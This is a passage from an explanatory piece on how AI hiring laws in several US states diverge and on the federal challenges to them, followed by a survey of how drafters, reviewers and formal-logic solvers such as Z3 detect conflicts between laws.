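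| Illinois HB 3773, since January 2026 | System that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions or recommendations, if an employer uses it in hiring | Yes | No discriminatory effect; no ZIP codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits; notice |

Colorado's act exempts tools that only summarize or organize applications for a person to read. This tool ranks them, which the act lists as one way to affect an outcome, so all 950 people are entitled to an explanation. If they all asked for human review and each review took ten minutes, the company would need about 158 hours, or four weeks of one person's time. How many get a review will probably depend on the phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable."

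Under California's privacy rules, a technology substantially replaces a human if the company uses its output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter does this for the fifty applicants but nobody does it for the other 950, so the same software is ADMT for most applicants and probably not for the rest. The company could avoid these rules by having people read every application with the ranking beside it, but Colorado's law would still apply if the ranking affected their choices.

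Whether New York City's law applies depends on how much weight the company gives the ranking. The ranking is the only criterion separating applicant 50 from applicant 51, so the law applies. The law wouldn't apply if the company gave equal weight to the rank, a skills test and years of experience.

### Two definitions in one state

California's privacy agency and its Civil Rights Council both finished rules on automated decisions in 2025. The council regulates "automated-decision systems", which include software that helps a person decide. The privacy agency regulates "automated decisionmaking technology", which doesn't include such software if the person is really involved. An earlier draft of the privacy rules also covered tools that substantially facilitate human decisions, which would have brought the two definitions closer, but the agency narrowed it.

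Discrimination rules need to cover tools that only advise, because a ranking can steer a conscientious recruiter towards a biased choice. A right to opt out of an automated decision matters most when a machine decides, so it can apply more narrowly. But the similar names can cause mistakes. A human resources manager whose lawyers conclude that the company's software "isn't ADMT" may not realize that another agency of the same state requires the company to keep the software's data for four years.

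Definitions also differ between states. The CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked Colorado to tighten its threshold, complaining that it is significantly lower than California's. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) says that Colorado's act applies to kinds of data that California's ADMT rules exempt, and expects the draft rules to influence AI policy more generally. A company that sells one product nationwide may find it easiest to follow the broader definition everywhere.

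### Looking for a contradiction

The five laws make ten pairs. Most pairs interact at several points, and for each pair the table gives the point that matters most for the ranking tool.

| Pair | Where they meet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, California privacy | Any ranking that affects the outcome; only decisions without human involvement | Divergence |
| Colorado, California civil rights | Records for three years; records for four | Divergence |
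| Colorado, New York City | Notice before use; notice ten business days before use | Divergence |
| Colorado, Illinois | Both require notice of the software | Overlap |
| California privacy, California civil rights | Two definitions of similar technology | Divergence |
| California privacy, New York City | Detailed notice; notice with a fixed lead time | Divergence |
| California privacy, Illinois | Both require notice of the software | Overlap |
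| California civil rights, New York City | Bias testing counts as evidence; bias testing is compulsory | Divergence |
| California civil rights, Illinois | Both forbid discriminatory effects | Overlap |
| New York City, Illinois | Ten business days' notice; no fixed period | Divergence |

None of the ten is a true contradiction. The company can send every applicant a detailed notice at least ten business days before it runs the software, commission a yearly audit, complete a risk assessment, keep records for four years, and offer explanations and human review to everyone it rejects. Notifying every applicant also deals with an ambiguity in the Illinois act, which covers recruitment but requires notice to employees, so it is unclear whether applicants must be told about the software.

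Several pairs of rules seem more contradictory at first than they are. California's privacy law lets people demand that a company delete their data, while the state's civil rights rules require the company to keep it. But the privacy law lets a company keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation, and the civil rights rules don't defer back to the privacy law, so the two don't form a circle as the AI Act's and the GDPR's rules on logs do. Illinois forbids using ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected traits, while New York City requires notice to candidates who live in the city, which means knowing their addresses. A program that matched "must use address" against "must not use ZIP code" might flag this pair, but that would be a false alarm, because a company can use addresses to send notices without using them to rank anyone.

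The most likely contradiction is between state and federal law. Suppose the fifty include 45 of the 800 applicants from the majority (5.6%) and 5 of the 200 from a minority (2.5%), so the minority's rate is 0.44 times the majority's. Illinois and California forbid hiring software with unlawful discriminatory effects, so the company wants to correct the ranking. The quickest way is to add points to the minority's scores or use a lower cutoff for them, but the federal Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust scores or cutoffs on employment tests by race. If such adjustments were the only possible correction, the company could not comply with both state and federal law.

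The employer can instead remove the criteria that cause the difference, show that they predict job performance, read more applications, or stop using the software. Like the conflict over avocados, this one is therefore not absolute. However, removing criteria may make the ranking less useful, and proving that they predict performance may cost more than the tool did.

New York City's audit requirement complicates this because the company must publish a summary that includes ratios like the 0.44. The city sets no minimum ratio, so a poor result is not a violation there, but a rejected applicant in Chicago can use the summary in a discrimination claim. Complying with one law thus produces evidence for a claim under another. In response, a cautious lawyer may argue that the recruiter's judgment outweighs the ranking, which would take the tool outside the New York law and end the audits.

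### The federal challenge

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge them. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the order with the case against Colorado. An executive order doesn't displace state law unless a statute gives it that force, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override these laws.

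xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026. It argued that the 2024 act compelled speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The United States joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. In the extract quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the government says that the act "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI". When outputs show disparities, the argument goes, companies will calibrate their systems by race and sex to avoid liability. xAI also attacked an exception that allowed AI to be used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

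This is a version of the score-adjustment problem and has the same weakness, because the 2024 act never required anyone to adjust scores by group. The exception for diversity was more vulnerable to challenge, since it singled out one kind of unequal treatment as acceptable. The new act drops both the exception and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and EPIC thinks some or all of the claims may now be moot. xAI could still challenge the notices as compelled speech, the phrase "materially influence" as vague, or the act's reach beyond Colorado.

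Weiser didn't fight for immediate enforcement. In August 2025 he had called the act "really problematic", a remark quoted in xAI's complaint (2026). On April 27 a magistrate judge granted the parties' request for a pause. The order bars the Attorney General from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. It covers violations of the 2024 act and of any replacement passed in the same session.

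The order gives xAI 28 days to file that request from the "final adoption of rulemaking" under the old act or its replacement. If Weiser adopts the rules on January 1, 2027, xAI has until January 29. Davis Wright Tremaine calculated a deadline of June 11, four weeks after Polis signed the new act, but the firm's shortened quotation of the order omits the phrase "final adoption of rulemaking". The court's docket, last updated on November 16, listed no request, which fits the later deadline.

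The new act will therefore probably be unenforceable at first, because only the Attorney General may enforce it and the order bars enforcement for violations in the first weeks or months. Applicants can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination law, which the act leaves intact.

The Trump administration has continued to challenge state AI laws. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal in July that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state had voted to repeal it. In August the Justice Department backed xAI against a Minnesota law that bans tools for making fake nude images of people, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On September 4 the judge refused to block that law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had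 not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed. The ruling is weak evidence of whether other state AI laws will survive, because it was based more on xAI's delay than on the law's merits.

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Jenner & Block reported in spring 2026 that preemption bills had so far been unsuccessful. The White House had sent Congress a legislative framework in March, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) links to the same campaign. Judging by the lawsuits, Congress had still not acted by the autumn. xAI's challenge to Minnesota in July relied only on the First Amendment, and the company would presumably have cited a federal preemption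 statute if one had supported its case.

### One federal rule or many state ones

The main argument for uniform federal rules is the cost of complying with different state laws. The company with the ranking tool can comply with all five laws, but first it has to find them, work out that its software falls fully under one Californian definition and only partly under another, and check again whenever a law changes. Three of the five begin to apply between January 2026 and January 2027. Small companies have fewer hires over which to spread the cost of this work. *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, published in 2024 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a patchwork could undermine innovation, investment and competition. State laws also raise a democratic objection, because if developers build to Colorado's definition for the whole country,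 people in Ohio live with rules that their own legislators never voted on.

Defenders of state laws answer that the alternative is often no rule at all. EPIC reports that 40 attorneys general, including Weiser, and hundreds of legislators opposed the ten-year moratorium, while Polis supported it. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI without creating federal duties to replace the state ones. In the hiring example, it could have removed the explanations Colorado requires and the audits New York requires. General discrimination law would still have applied, but rejected applicants would have found it harder to learn that software had ranked them.

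A state's mistakes also affect fewer people and can be easier to correct. Colorado passed a law that its own governor and Attorney General thought flawed, and it replaced the law within two years. A federal statute with the same flaws would have bound every state, and Congress might have taken much longer to amend it. But nobody ever enforced Colorado's impact assessment requirements, so the state dropped them without knowing whether they reduce discrimination, having learned mostly how much companies objected to them.

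A federal law might not make the rules uniform. If it set only minimum duties, states could add their own, and every divergence in the table could remain. To remove them, Congress would have to forbid states to add anything, as it did for slaughterhouses, and then decide what counts as an AI law. California's civil rights rules interpret a general ban on discrimination, and Illinois put its AI provisions into its human rights statute. If Congress displaced laws "on AI", courts could spend years deciding whether that covered either of them.

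## How drafters and reviewers look for conflicts

A careful reader could have found many of the mismatches described so far by comparing the two texts, such as the aviation articles that the AI Act's drafters left out or the wrong subsection in Colorado's list of early start dates. Legislatures and governments employ people to make these comparisons. Their checks run in a rough order, from the drafter's choice of words to reviews held years after the law takes effect.

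### Borrowed definitions

Drafters can prevent some divergences by reusing terms from existing law with the meanings already defined there. The *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission for drafters of EU laws, asks them to keep terms consistent with acts already in force, especially in the same field. The *Manual on Drafting Style* (1995), from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers write bills for members, warns against "utraquistic subterfuges", or using one word in two senses in the same draft.

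Lawmakers often borrow an idea from another law but define it in their own words. In April 2024 Colorado added "neural data", such as readings of brain activity, to the sensitive data its privacy law protects, and California did the same that September. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) had commented in July that the Californian bill would encourage consistency with other states' laws, but the two definitions differ. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2024) describes California's as narrower because it leaves out information inferred from non-neural data. Colorado's is narrower in another way, because it covers neural data only if somebody uses them, or intends to, for identification. A company whose headset reads brain waves to help people concentrate, and never uses the readings to identify anyone, therefore handles sensitive data in California but probably not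 in Colorado.

A drafter can copy a definition into the new law or refer to the section that contains it. A copy stays the same when the original changes, so the two definitions may no longer match. A reference can keep them the same, but then an amendment to the original also changes the other law, perhaps in ways nobody checked. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), for example, specified that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. A statute that borrows this definition by reference may now cover such systems too, if a court reads the reference as including later amendments.

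### Conforming amendments, savings clauses and cross-references

A new law often makes sentences in older laws wrong. Drafters fix these with conforming amendments, which they usually collect at the end of the bill. The *Joint Practical Guide* also tells them to repeal expressly whatever the new act makes redundant. Drafters find the affected sentences mainly by searching, so the results depend on the words they search for. A drafter of a driverless-truck law who searched the federal rules for "automated" would have missed the warning-triangle rule, which mentions only a driver. A search for "driver" would have found it, along with a large part of traffic law.

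Drafters rely on savings clauses to cover the laws they miss. These clauses don't locate conflicts, so whoever has to comply must find them. Drafters can also write the opposite kind of clause, under which the new law applies "notwithstanding" others. If two laws both apply "notwithstanding any other law", a court must again choose between the later law and the more specific one. If each law defers to the other, the references are circular, as with the AI Act's rule on logs and the GDPR's right to erasure. The *Joint Practical Guide* tells drafters to avoid circular references, so by the EU's own standard that pair comes close to a drafting fault, though a fairly harmless one.

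Drafting offices also check that the section numbers in a bill are right. Software can easily spot a reference to a section that doesn't exist, but a reference to a real section on the wrong subject is much harder to spot, as when FMCSA swapped two section numbers in its notice about truck beacons. Somebody has to read the cited section and check whether it fits the provision that cites it.

### A table of duties

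To find where one law requires what another forbids, a drafter has to compare the duties themselves, because word searches and number checks won't reveal the conflict. The drafter can do this by hand in a table. Araszkiewicz and colleagues base a computer model on the same idea. They split each provision into its type (such as obligation, permission or prohibition), the person it binds, the action, the object and the condition. Two provisions may contradict each other if their types are opposed and the other elements overlap.

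Suppose a state senator proposes a bill to protect job applicants' privacy. Section 3 requires employers to delete a rejected applicant's data after 30 days. The state already has a law on hiring software, loosely modelled on Colorado's. Section 12 of that law requires three years of record-keeping, and section 14 grants a right to human review. All three sections are invented.

| Duty | Actor | Act | Data | Trigger | Period |
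|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft section 3 | Employer | Delete | Applicant's personal data | Rejection | Within 30 days |
| Existing section 12 | Employer | Keep | Records of how it reached the decision | Hiring decision | Three years |
| Existing section 14 | Employer | Have a person review the decision | Application and score | Applicant's request, up to 60 days after rejection | Within 30 days of the request |

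The drafter compares the first two rows column by column. The actor is the same. The acts are opposites, because a duty to keep something is a duty not to delete it. The data partly overlap. Both sections cover the CV, the software's score and the recruiter's notes, but only section 3 covers an emergency contact's phone number. A rejection triggers both sections, because it is a hiring decision. If the employer rejects an applicant on 1 March 2027, section 3 requires it to delete the CV by 31 March 2027, but section 12 forbids deletion until 1 March 2030. The employer can't comply with both sections for any rejected applicant, so this is a true contradiction.

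Section 3 conflicts with section 14 only for some applicants. An applicant who asks for a review on 15 April 2027 is within the 60-day limit, but the employer deleted the application two weeks earlier and has nothing to review.

The senator could change 30 days to three years, which would remove the contradiction and most of the point of the bill. Adding "except as otherwise required by law" would be quicker, but it would leave each employer to work out which records the exception covers. A narrower repair names them:

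> An employer shall delete a rejected applicant's personal data within 30 days of the rejection, except records that section 12 requires it to keep. It shall use those records only to show compliance with section 12.

The drafter should then fill in the table again, because a repair adds duties of its own. The second sentence seems to protect privacy, but it forbids the employer to use the score for anything except proving compliance. An applicant who asks for a review on 15 April would still be entitled to one, and the employer would now have the data but couldn't lawfully use them for the review. The wording also doesn't require the employer to delete the records when the three years end. A better version fixes both problems:

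> An employer shall delete a rejected applicant's personal data within 30 days of the rejection, except records that section 12 or another law requires it to keep. The employer shall use those records only to show compliance with that law or to review the decision under section 14, and shall delete them within 30 days after the last duty to keep them ends.

The words "or another law" are meant for an employer that also hires in California, where the civil rights rules require employers to keep records for four years.

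The method takes a lot of work. Checking a bill with 40 duties against a body of law with 500 means comparing 20,000 pairs, though sorting the rows by actor and data removes most of them. Each row also depends on how the drafter interprets the law. Another drafter might read "records of how it reached the decision" as a short memo that needn't contain personal data, and would find no contradiction. The table also misses conflicts with any law left out of it.

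### Legislative counsel and the regulators

In larger legislatures, a professional office does most of the checking for conflicts. The US Congress has about a dozen nonpartisan support offices, which Cross and Gluck (2023) call its bureaucracy. These offices include the House and Senate Offices of the Legislative Counsel, which turn members' policies into statutory text.

Oei and Osofsky (2019), in *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting*, studied how Congress drafts tax law. They emailed 45 current and former government staff who had worked on tax bills over four decades, at congressional committees, the Treasury and elsewhere, and interviewed 26 of them. Interviewees said that Legislative Counsel considered how a proposed change would interact with existing tax law, and that nearly everyone else deferred to its lawyers on wording. Members of Congress generally did not read the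 text, and one interviewee said staff sometimes kept it from them so that it wouldn't leak to lobbyists. Checking for conflicts therefore depended on a small number of specialists.

Several interviewees said that drafters would ideally work out how a new provision affects other provisions, but that immense time pressure made them less thorough than they should have been.

Interviewees also described a process that Oei and Osofsky compare to a layer cake. When an old rule needed changing, drafters added an exception or a new provision and left the original words alone, because courts had interpreted those words, the Treasury had written regulations on them, and other sections cited them. Adding a layer preserves these connections, so it prevents some conflicts. But it also leaves exceptions far from the rules they modify, sometimes without a cross-reference, and a later drafter in a hurry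 may not find them.

Mistakes are hard to remove once they are in the code. Congress can pass a technical corrections bill, but interviewees said that senators attach unrelated proposals to such bills. Some members prefer to leave a law they dislike uncorrected, because its flaws make a later reform more likely. Corrections were easiest for laws that the same Congress had just passed. One interviewee guessed that it might take hundreds of hours to get a clearer version of a single section through Congress, even if its meaning stayed the same.

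These are recollections, some of them decades old, from people who recommended one another to the researchers, and the House's Legislative Counsel declined to take part. The results fit Bressman and Gluck's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2014), a survey of 137 congressional drafters from all fields, who repeatedly said that staffing, structure and process drive the details of drafting. Neither study counted the conflicts that drafters missed, like the one over home sales in US tax law, so there is no way to calculate what share of conflicts a drafting office catches. Tax drafters may also find conflicts more easily than most, because their rules are mostly in one code that a small group of experts knows well. The duties that apply to a hiring tool are spread over privacy, employment and civil rights law, and few drafters know all three.

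Legislative staff can consult the regulators who administer the older laws. In the United States this often happens through "technical drafting assistance", in which a federal agency comments confidentially on a bill that congressional staff have written. *Legislating in the Shadows* (Walker, 2017) finds that this practice helps Congress avoid needless disruption of existing statutes, because the agency knows how its own rules fit together. The agency can't be expected to know another agency's rules as well, and it has interests of its own. Walker also points out that the practice gives the agency an active but opaque role in lawmaking. Consultation in the EU is more open. The data protection authorities published their opinion on the AI Omnibus while legislators were still working on the law, so anyone could compare their objections with the final text.

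### Seeing a bill as a change to the law

American bills are hard to check partly because drafters write many of them as instructions for editing other laws. Representative Tom Graves complained in Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019) that a bill can include the words "strike this", and "it could be striking 100 pages of current law". Since 1929 the House's Ramseyer Rule has required committees to show how the bills they report would change existing law. For a large bill, committee staff could spend weeks applying thousands of amendments by hand. A newer rule, described in Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI*, requires a searchable electronic comparison for bills that reach the House floor.

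*Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023) describes the software that now produces these comparisons. The software looks for phrases such as "is amended", translates each instruction into a formal command to strike, insert or renumber something, and carries out the command on a copy of the current law. Its developers analysed 284,094 amending phrases from about 28,000 bills to build it. On bills from the Congress of 2021–22, it parsed 94.5% of 194,151 amendments and completed 69% of them. In about 12% of cases it could not find the text that the amendment cited, and in about 11% it found the text but could not carry out the instruction.

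Some of these failures are useful. If a bill strikes the word "President" from a paragraph where it appears twice, the software warns the drafter that the instruction is ambiguous. An instruction may also fail because another amendment has already changed the same words. Other failures occur because the United States has no single, complete and up-to-date electronic text of its laws. Without a count of each kind, the 69% is a poor measure of how many drafting errors the software finds.

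It also can't detect a contradiction in meaning. The invented bill on applicants' data adds a new section and amends nothing, so a comparison with current law would show section 12 unchanged and raise no warning. The Office of the Clerk of the House's *Comparative Print Project* (2021) acknowledged this limit. It said free-standing provisions are as important as amendments and described a separate viewer meant to make sure staff still read the whole bill.

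Use of the software is growing. *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), from the Office of the Clerk of the House, reported in July that more than 400 House staff could compare bills with current law, along with over 70 Senate staff in a pilot. A few House staff are trying another program from the Library of Congress that finds bills with similar text, which might reveal overlaps. The Clerk cites positive feedback and few requests for help as evidence of success, but these don't show that the software has prevented any mistakes.

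### Two bills that erase each other

Two California bills can conflict even if their authors don't disagree. A bill that amends a section of code reprints the whole section as amended. If two bills amend the same section in one session, each reprints it without the other's change. Under *Cal. Gov. Code § 9605*, words missing from the reprinted section count as repealed. The Secretary of State gives each new law a chapter number, and the California Globe quotes the rule that the statute with the higher number presumably prevails. The bill with the higher number can therefore delete the other's amendment by accident, which people at the Capitol call "chaptering out".

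On September 28, 2024, California's governor approved two bills that amended section 1798.140 of the Civil Code, a list of 37 lettered definitions. Assembly Bill 1008 added AI systems to the forms that personal information can take, and Senate Bill 1223 concerned neural data. AB 1008 became Chapter 802 (Plural Policy, 2024), and SB 1223 became Chapter 887 (CalMatters, *SB 1223*, 2024). If SB 1223 had reprinted the section with only its own change, the reference to AI systems would have disappeared from the law without anyone having voted to remove it.

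The bills avoided this through "double-jointing" amendments. AB 1008 contained two versions of section 1798.140, one with only its own changes and one with the changes from both bills. The combined version would operate only if both bills amended the section, both took effect by January 1, 2025, and AB 1008 came last. SB 1223 had a matching clause, and because it came last, its combined version became law. The precaution came late in the session. LexBlog reported the neural data text in AB 1008 near the end of the session, and the legislature's record shows that the bill was last amended on August 23, a week before the final votes.

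California's Office of Legislative Counsel routinely writes to the authors when two bills would change the same section, in a letter that Capitol Weekly calls a "conflict notification". In *How Prevalent Are Double-Jointing Amendments*, the Sacramento lobbyist Micheli (2025) counted 214 bills with double-jointing amendments in the 2023–24 session and 91 in 2025 alone. Every two-year session since 1999 has had between 140 and 221. Since a computer can compare section numbers, the check probably misses few conflicts of this kind.

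The office uses "conflict" narrowly, though, to mean two or more bills that amend the same code section in one year (Micheli, 2022, *What Is a Conflict in California Legislation*). If one bill required employers to delete applicants' data and another, in a different code, required them to keep it, neither bill's author would get a letter. Two bills that amend the same section do trigger a letter even when they are compatible, like the AI and neural data bills.

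Instead of double-jointing two bills, drafters can specify which bill's version of a shared section prevails. Micheli's *More insights on drafting legislation in California, Part I* quotes a 2025 water bill under which the other bill's version prevails "whether that act is chaptered before or after this act". Drafters then don't have to write a combined version, but the water bill's own change to that section is lost.

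### Review by a central body

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the most important draft rules from US federal agencies and consults other agencies about them. Executive Order 12866, which has governed this review since 1993, directs agencies to avoid rules that duplicate or are inconsistent with those of other agencies. OIRA can therefore notice when two federal agencies are about to require incompatible things. However, it mostly reviews new rules. The warning-triangle rule dates from 1972, eight years before the office existed, and no new federal rule came up for review when Texas legalised driverless trucks in 2017.

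The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the European Commission, reviews impact assessments, which study the likely effects of a planned law. It gave the AI Act's first assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and a revised version a positive one in March 2021. The Board can object that an assessment ignores overlaps with older law, but it doesn't check the law's articles line by line, and it finishes before Parliament and the Council amend them. In 2023, for example, Parliament added a requirement for a fundamental rights impact assessment, which overlaps with the GDPR's data protection assessment.

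### China's filing and review

China checks local regulations and other lower rules after their adoption through "filing and review" (*bei'an shencha*). The bodies that issue these rules file them with a higher authority, which checks them against higher law. Hand (2013), in *Understanding China's System for Addressing Legislative Conflicts*, traces the conflicts to vague national laws, to local governments that protect their industries or raise money through fees, and to lower rules that nobody updates when higher law changes. In 2007, for example, the Suzhou Salt Bureau seized a company's industrial salt and fined it for lacking a local transport licence. The Supreme People's Court later concluded that national law did not allow the licence requirement or the penalties.

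Hand judged the system weak at the time. The reviewing bodies could annul conflicting rules but rarely if ever did, and the central ones never answered citizens who reported conflicts. The main problem was limited capacity to review so many rules. At the end of 2011 China had 239 national laws, 714 administrative regulations, 8,921 local regulations and about 12,000 other rules, plus lower-level official documents that may have numbered in the millions. The system was more effective than the lack of annulments suggests, because reviewers preferred to consult the issuing body and let it correct its own rule.

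The system has since become more responsive, at least formally. A 2015 amendment to the Legislation Law requires reviewers to reply to citizens who report conflicts, and since 2017 the national legislature's staff have published a yearly report on the reviews. Liu and Tan (2026) write in *TypedCSIP* that reviewers still examine thousands of provisions by hand each year, find the exact point of any conflict, and draft the smallest change that removes it.

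Liu and Tan use a collection of Chinese provisions that sorts conflicts by whether the lower rule departs from higher law on responsibilities, conditions, sanctions or definitions. Of 574 conflicting provisions in one part of the collection, 229 concerned responsibilities and 48 concerned definitions. These examples were gathered to test software, so the proportions among all Chinese regulations may differ. Many corrections in the collection are identical or nearly so, because different local rules often break the same higher law in the same way. A reviewer who finds one conflict can therefore search for the same mistake in other local rules.

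Filing and review works best when one law ranks above the other, because the reviewer then knows which text to change. It would help less with the AI Act and the GDPR, which have equal rank, or with two states' hiring laws.

### After the vote

A delayed start date gives people outside the legislature time to find what the drafters missed. Companies are good at this because they know their own operations, and their objections to Colorado's 2024 act helped get it replaced. But they look mainly for duties that cost them money, so they are unlikely to report that a law protects applicants too little.

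Years later, the European Commission may carry out a fitness check, which evaluates a group of related laws together, including whether they are coherent. It can therefore find overlaps that nobody would see by reviewing one bill at a time. In November 2025, on the day it proposed the AI Omnibus, the Commission began a fitness check of its digital laws and asked for evidence of their combined effects. By the time such a check starts, companies have usually paid for the duplicate paperwork. The check produces a report, so any problems it finds remain until legislators amend the laws.

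## Checking laws with formal logic

A drafter with a table of duties can carefully compare a few dozen pairs, but not 20,000. A solver can do much of the comparing once someone has translated the laws into symbols. Sarah Lawsky is the legal scholar who found the inconsistency over home sales in US tax law. In *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* (2024), she lists checking statutes for consistency as one use of such translations.

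### Turning two laws into a question

Suppose again that one law requires a clinic to delete a scan after 30 days and another requires it to keep the scan for a year. The person encoding the laws first splits each one into a condition and a result. The condition in both is that a clinic holds a patient's scan. Both results restrict the day d on which the clinic deletes the scan, so the first law becomes d = 30 and the second d ≥ 365. The solver then looks for a value of d that satisfies both formulas, finds none, and returns "unsatisfiable".

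If one law requires a company to report a software failure within 72 hours and another within 24, the formulas are t ≤ 72 and t ≤ 24, where t is the number of hours the company takes to report. The solver returns "satisfiable" and gives an example, such as t = 20. If someone wrote the deadlines as t = 72 and t = 24 instead, the solver would report a contradiction that the laws don't contain.

Researchers who encode laws often use Z3, a solver from Microsoft that handles numbers as well as true-or-false statements. They must first define what it means for the results of two rules to disagree. Then they generally use Z3 to search for a set of facts under which both rules apply and their results disagree.

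### A definition and a conflict that escapes it

*GReX* (An, Rhim and Kim, 2025) defines conflict between rules for a study of Korean criminal law. A rule consists of a set of conditions and a judgment. Two rules conflict if and only if their judgments differ and one rule's conditions include all of the other's. For example, Korea's Criminal Act punishes anyone who ingests opium with up to five years in prison, while its Narcotics Control Act punishes anyone who uses narcotic drugs with up to ten years in prison or a fine. Ingesting opium is a way of using a narcotic drug, so the opium rule has all the conditions of the drug rule plus one more. The penalties also differ, so the two rules conflict.

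This definition works well where one rule is a special case of another, but it misses the conflict facing a driver who reaches a red light in front of a military base, where stopping is forbidden. The only condition of the rule to stop is a red light, and the only condition of the rule against stopping is a base. Neither set of conditions includes the other, so the definition doesn't count this as a conflict, even though the driver can't obey both rules. The model that Araszkiewicz and colleagues built would catch this case, because it needs only one narrower situation that falls under both rules.

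Outside criminal law, compatible requirements can also count as conflicts under this definition. The US rule on stopped trucks, for example, requires the driver to switch on the hazard flashers and set out triangles. These are different results under identical conditions, but the driver can do both. Unlike two prison terms for one act, two duties may both apply without conflict. For duties, the encoder therefore has to ask whether anyone can fulfil both, which a solver can check.

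### The bias test in symbols

The AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems to look for bias, and the GDPR forbids them to use ethnicity data unless an exception applies. Suppose there were no exception for bias tests. Let H mean that a company sells a high-risk system, T that it tests the system for ethnic bias, and S that it processes data on people's ethnicity. → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

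1. H → T (the AI Act's duty)
2. T → S (a test for ethnic bias takes ethnicity data)
3. ¬S (the GDPR's ban)
4. H (this company sells such a system)

Formulas 4 and 1 give T. T and formula 2 give S, which formula 3 denies. The company's only choices are whether to test and whether to use the data, so a reader can also check all four combinations by hand:

| Tests? | Uses the data? | What goes wrong |
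|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Breaks the GDPR's ban (3) |
| Yes | No | Impossible, since the test needs the data (2) |
| No | Yes | Breaks the duty (1) and the ban (3) |
| No | No | Breaks the duty (1) |

With twenty yes-or-no choices instead of two, the table would have over a million rows, so a person needs the solver.

Z3 can also return an "unsat core", a subset of the formulas that contradict one another on their own. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a system for criminal cases that uses unsat cores to identify the conflicting facts when a prosecution program and a defence program disagree. A drafter checking hundreds of legal provisions could use the core to find the few to read.

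Here the core contains all four formulas, and removing any of them ends the conflict. Removing formula 1 means repealing the duty, and removing formula 4 means that the company leaves the market. Formula 2 would go if synthetic data could do the job. The drafters instead weakened formula 3 by adding an exception. With E for "the company meets the exception's conditions", the ban becomes:

3a. S → E

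Now the solver returns "satisfiable", with H, T, S and E all true. The company can obey both laws by testing under the exception's conditions.

But the formulas don't yet limit when E can be true. One of the exception's conditions is that nobody passes the data to "other parties", which the Act doesn't define. Suppose a company can run its test only on a rented cloud service, which we write as C. If "other parties" includes cloud services, the encoder has to add C and C → ¬E. The company must then meet the exception's conditions but can't, so the solver again returns "unsatisfiable". If the phrase excludes cloud services, the encoder leaves out the second formula and the conflict doesn't arise. The solver can work out the consequences of each reading but can't determine which is right.

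### Why "the rules can all hold" proves little

Formula 4 is needed because formulas 1 to 3 can all be true without it, even if the exception is removed. The solver makes H, T and S false, which describes a company that doesn't sell high-risk systems, doesn't test and holds no ethnicity data. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Most legal duties are conditional, so even a badly contradictory code can pass a check that leaves out such a formula, on the assumption that nobody does anything the code regulates.

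A useful check therefore has two stages. The encoder first checks whether the conditions of both rules can hold together. For the driver, they can, because a red light can stand in front of a base. The encoder then fixes those facts and checks whether any conduct complies with both rules. The rules conflict because their conditions can hold together and no conduct then complies with both. The formula ∃f ∀c ¬(A(f, c) ∧ B(f, c)) covers both stages. It reads "there are facts f such that no conduct c complies with both law A and law B".

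Whoever encodes the laws has to decide what counts as a fact and what counts as conduct. If selling high-risk systems is conduct, the company can always comply by not selling them, and the bias conflict disappears. The US Supreme Court has rejected the argument that a seller can escape conflicting laws by leaving the market. Formula 4 takes the same position by treating H as a fact.

*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026), which applies Z3 to financial regulation, treats the law as fixed and the facts of a case as adjustable. Each fact has a weight, and the solver looks for the changes with the lowest total weight that restore compliance. This is useful to a bank that wants to know what to fix, but not to a legislator. For the company's four formulas, with only H adjustable, it would recommend that the company stop selling. The procedure also has the encoder refine the formulas whenever the encoded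 laws are inconsistent, until the solver finds them consistent. This corrects encoding mistakes, but it also removes any real conflict between the laws from the formulas.

Solvers can look for the milder misfits as well, with different questions:

| Misfit | Example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Delete after 30 days; keep for a year | Can anyone comply with both? | No |
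| Divergence | Report within 24 hours; report within 72 | Both can be met, but can anyone meet one and break the other? | Yes, by reporting after 48 hours |
| Overlap | Two identical yearly risk assessments | Same question | No |
| Gap | One law excludes software; the other excludes medical products | Is there a product that neither law covers? | Yes, a diagnostic app |

A solver can answer the last question only after a person specifies which products the laws ought to cover. Otherwise, it could report a bicycle as a gap, because a bicycle also falls outside both laws.

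### Rules with exceptions

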